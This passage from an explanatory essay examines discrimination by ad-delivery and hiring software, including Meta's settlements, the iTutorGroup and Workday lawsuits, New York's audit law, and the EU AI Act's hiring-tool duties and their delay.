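The case was about housing in the United States, but Meta said it would also extend the new system to American job and credit advertisements, which the settlement hadn't required. Those categories did not include education. In 2024 Imana and colleagues found that Meta showed for-profit colleges' advertisements to a larger share of Black users than comparable advertisements for public universities. Some for-profit colleges have a history of misleading students, so in this case the harm could come from seeing more advertisements.

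In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness bought job advertisements from Meta without targeting either sex and found that Meta showed those for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. Global Witness and local women's rights groups complained to national equality bodies. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year, calling the practice indirect discrimination.

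These rulings came six years after researchers published evidence of the same kind of skew in the United States, and more than two years after Meta agreed to a technical remedy there. The company therefore knew about the problem and had a way to reduce it, but it had not been ordered to do so in Europe, and neither equality body can fine it.

Court supervision under the American order was due to end on June 27, 2026, along with Meta's obligation to meet the targets and let a reviewer check that it had. By then the Justice Department had turned against the federal guidelines on adverse impact in hiring, so it had little reason to seek an extension. Researchers can still buy pairs of advertisements and measure who sees them, as they did in 2019, which is probably the best remaining check on whether the repair lasts.

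### Suing over one's own rejection

People harmed by a hiring tool can also go to court without waiting for a regulator's audit. Sometimes one applicant is enough to expose a rule. Software used by iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, allegedly rejected about 200 applicants because they were women over 55 or men over 60. Digiday's *What a landmark AI hiring bias lawsuit means for employers and candidates* describes how a rejected applicant resubmitted the same résumé with a different birth date and got an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, and iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023.

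That applicant had run a paired test with a single pair of résumés. It worked because the software allegedly rejected everyone above a certain age. If it had only lowered older applicants' scores slightly, the second résumé could easily have got the same answer as the first.

Derek Mobley's case against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, is closer to the usual situation. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

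Mobley's hundred rejections are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. As with the pymetrics games, one vendor's software may have judged every application, and it could have rejected the same résumé each time for a legitimate reason. To show bias, Mobley needed records of how the software treated other people.

A lawsuit can produce real repairs. In July 2024 a judge allowed a hiring discrimination case against Workday to continue on the theory that the software vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers, even though it did not do the hiring. Vendor liability matters because a vendor's software may affect applicants to thousands of employers, and only the vendor can change it. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who had been denied recommendations by Workday's tools since September 2020. Workday, which denies the allegations,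 told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period.

In May 2025, the court ruled that the applicants' claims were similar enough to start handling together, but it did not decide whether the tools discriminate. The case had taken 27 months to reach that point. The group claim covered only age, so a finding for the applicants would not show how the software treats people of different races or people with disabilities.

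Litigation is a slow and uneven route to repair, but it can force a company to hand over records that neither a complainant nor an outside auditor could otherwise see. It also depends on the law recognising adverse impact without intent. Hall reports in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* that New York State wrote this into its human rights law in December 2025, while federal agencies had orders to give such claims low priority. Illinois made it a civil rights violation from January 2026 to use AI in employment decisions when the effect is discriminatory, and it bans the use of postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups.

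Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, doesn't require bias audits, but Cunningham and Witt explain that courts may consider an employer's testing for bias when someone sues. This gives employers a reason to run good tests. The value of that incentive will depend on whether judges can tell a serious audit from one based on random numbers.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the company that develops a system and on those that use it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and targeting job advertisements, so the kind of system in the Dutch and French cases may well fall under the law.

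| Duty | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- |
| Bias testing | Examine training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them |
| Monitoring after sale | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, under a written plan |
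| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities about serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them |

Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and injuries, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could be reportable. Users of the system must monitor it too and tell the developer if something goes wrong. At least as the law is written, this connects individual reports with the duty to measure the whole system.

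The Act also addresses a problem that weakened the New York audits by letting companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. Developers therefore can't claim that privacy law made all testing impossible.

These duties were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to hiring, credit and similar uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless the developer changes their design significantly, which gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline and avoid major changes afterward.

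Like New York's law, the Act sets no maximum gap between groups. Developers of hiring tools usually check their own compliance, without an outside auditor. But the maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. New York's maximum is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a violation that lasts a year.

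### Cost, silence and who pays the auditor

A fine deters a company only if the company thinks it is likely enough to be caught. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and a company that skips it would owe $200,000 if caught. A company that thinks only about money will commission the audit if its chance of being caught is above 10%. With two complaints in two years and one problem found among 32 companies, few employers in New York would have thought their chance of being caught was that high.

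The law still seems to have deterred some employers. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some avoided automated tools altogether, even without enforcement. This doesn't show whether applicants benefited, because an employer that gives up biased software may go back to biased recruiters, whom the law doesn't require anyone to audit.

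Publishing results can also discourage honest testing. Because there is no pass mark, an employer gains little from testing more closely. If it measures each job separately, it may find a ratio of 0.6 and face lawsuits from rejected applicants after publishing it. A competitor that decides its tool isn't covered publishes nothing, so nobody gets evidence to use against it.

Pooling keeps the cost down because a vendor can pay for one audit and let all its customers post it. It may be the only feasible option for a small employer with 40 applicants a year, since an audit of 40 people would not be informative. A large employer that uses pooled results mostly avoids the work of finding out how its own applicants fare. A law could reasonably allow pooling for small employers and require separate figures from any employer with enough applicants.

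Auditors have their own interests. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped develop the tool or has a financial stake in the employer or vendor, but the company being audited can still choose and pay the auditor. The market is also small, with three firms producing more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One of them, DCI Consulting Group, produced all the audits with unexplained duplicate results. It also employs Timko and Schmidt, who end their account of the Comptroller's criticism by offering the firm's services. This doesn't show that the firm did poor work, and the duplicates may have been legal, but an auditor's name on a report is not much of a guarantee when outsiders can't see the data.

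### What the effective interventions had in common

Laws and settlements aren't the only outside pressure. After *Gender Shades* named three face-analysis companies, all three reduced their errors without any legal order, and that makes a useful comparison:

| Intervention | What it measured or controlled | Numerical target | Check afterwards | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Gender Shades* | Errors for each group | No | The same test, rerun by a researcher on the original team | Much smaller gaps |
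| Facebook's 2019 settlement | The options offered to advertisers | No | Outside researchers tested delivery | Delivery stayed skewed |
| Meta's 2022 settlement | Who saw each housing advertisement | Yes | An outside reviewer, under a court's supervision | Less skew, at a higher cost to advertisers |
| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates, often pooled | No | Little until the Comptroller's audit | Published figures, but no known pattern of repairs |

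In both successful cases, outsiders measured how the product treated people, and someone measured it again after the company said it had made changes. Removing an option or publishing a document wouldn't have been enough. A legal target wasn't essential, since *Gender Shades* had none, but the companies in that case had an unusually easy choice because more accurate face analysis pleased both critics and customers. Meta's repair made its advertisements more expensive, and the company adopted it because of the lawsuit.

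Hiring software probably resembles the second case more than the first. A vendor may have to persuade employers to accept a different ranking of applicants, and bad publicity might not be enough to make it try. Four cases can't establish a rule, especially as the companies, products and years differ, but they suggest what would make New York's law more effective.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcement agency, which would post them in one place and keep the old ones. Employers had been posting new audits at the same web addresses as the old ones, so earlier results disappeared. The filings should identify the version of the tool. Anyone could then see whether a low ratio had improved a year later and whether the tool had changed in the meantime.

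The city could then require more than publication when an employer's own data show a large and statistically reliable gap for a job. The employer would have to look for the cause, say what it changed and have a different auditor repeat the measurement on new applicants. The law would not presume that every gap is unlawful, since some will have a legitimate explanation, but it would stop employers from publishing the same bad result every year without acting on it.
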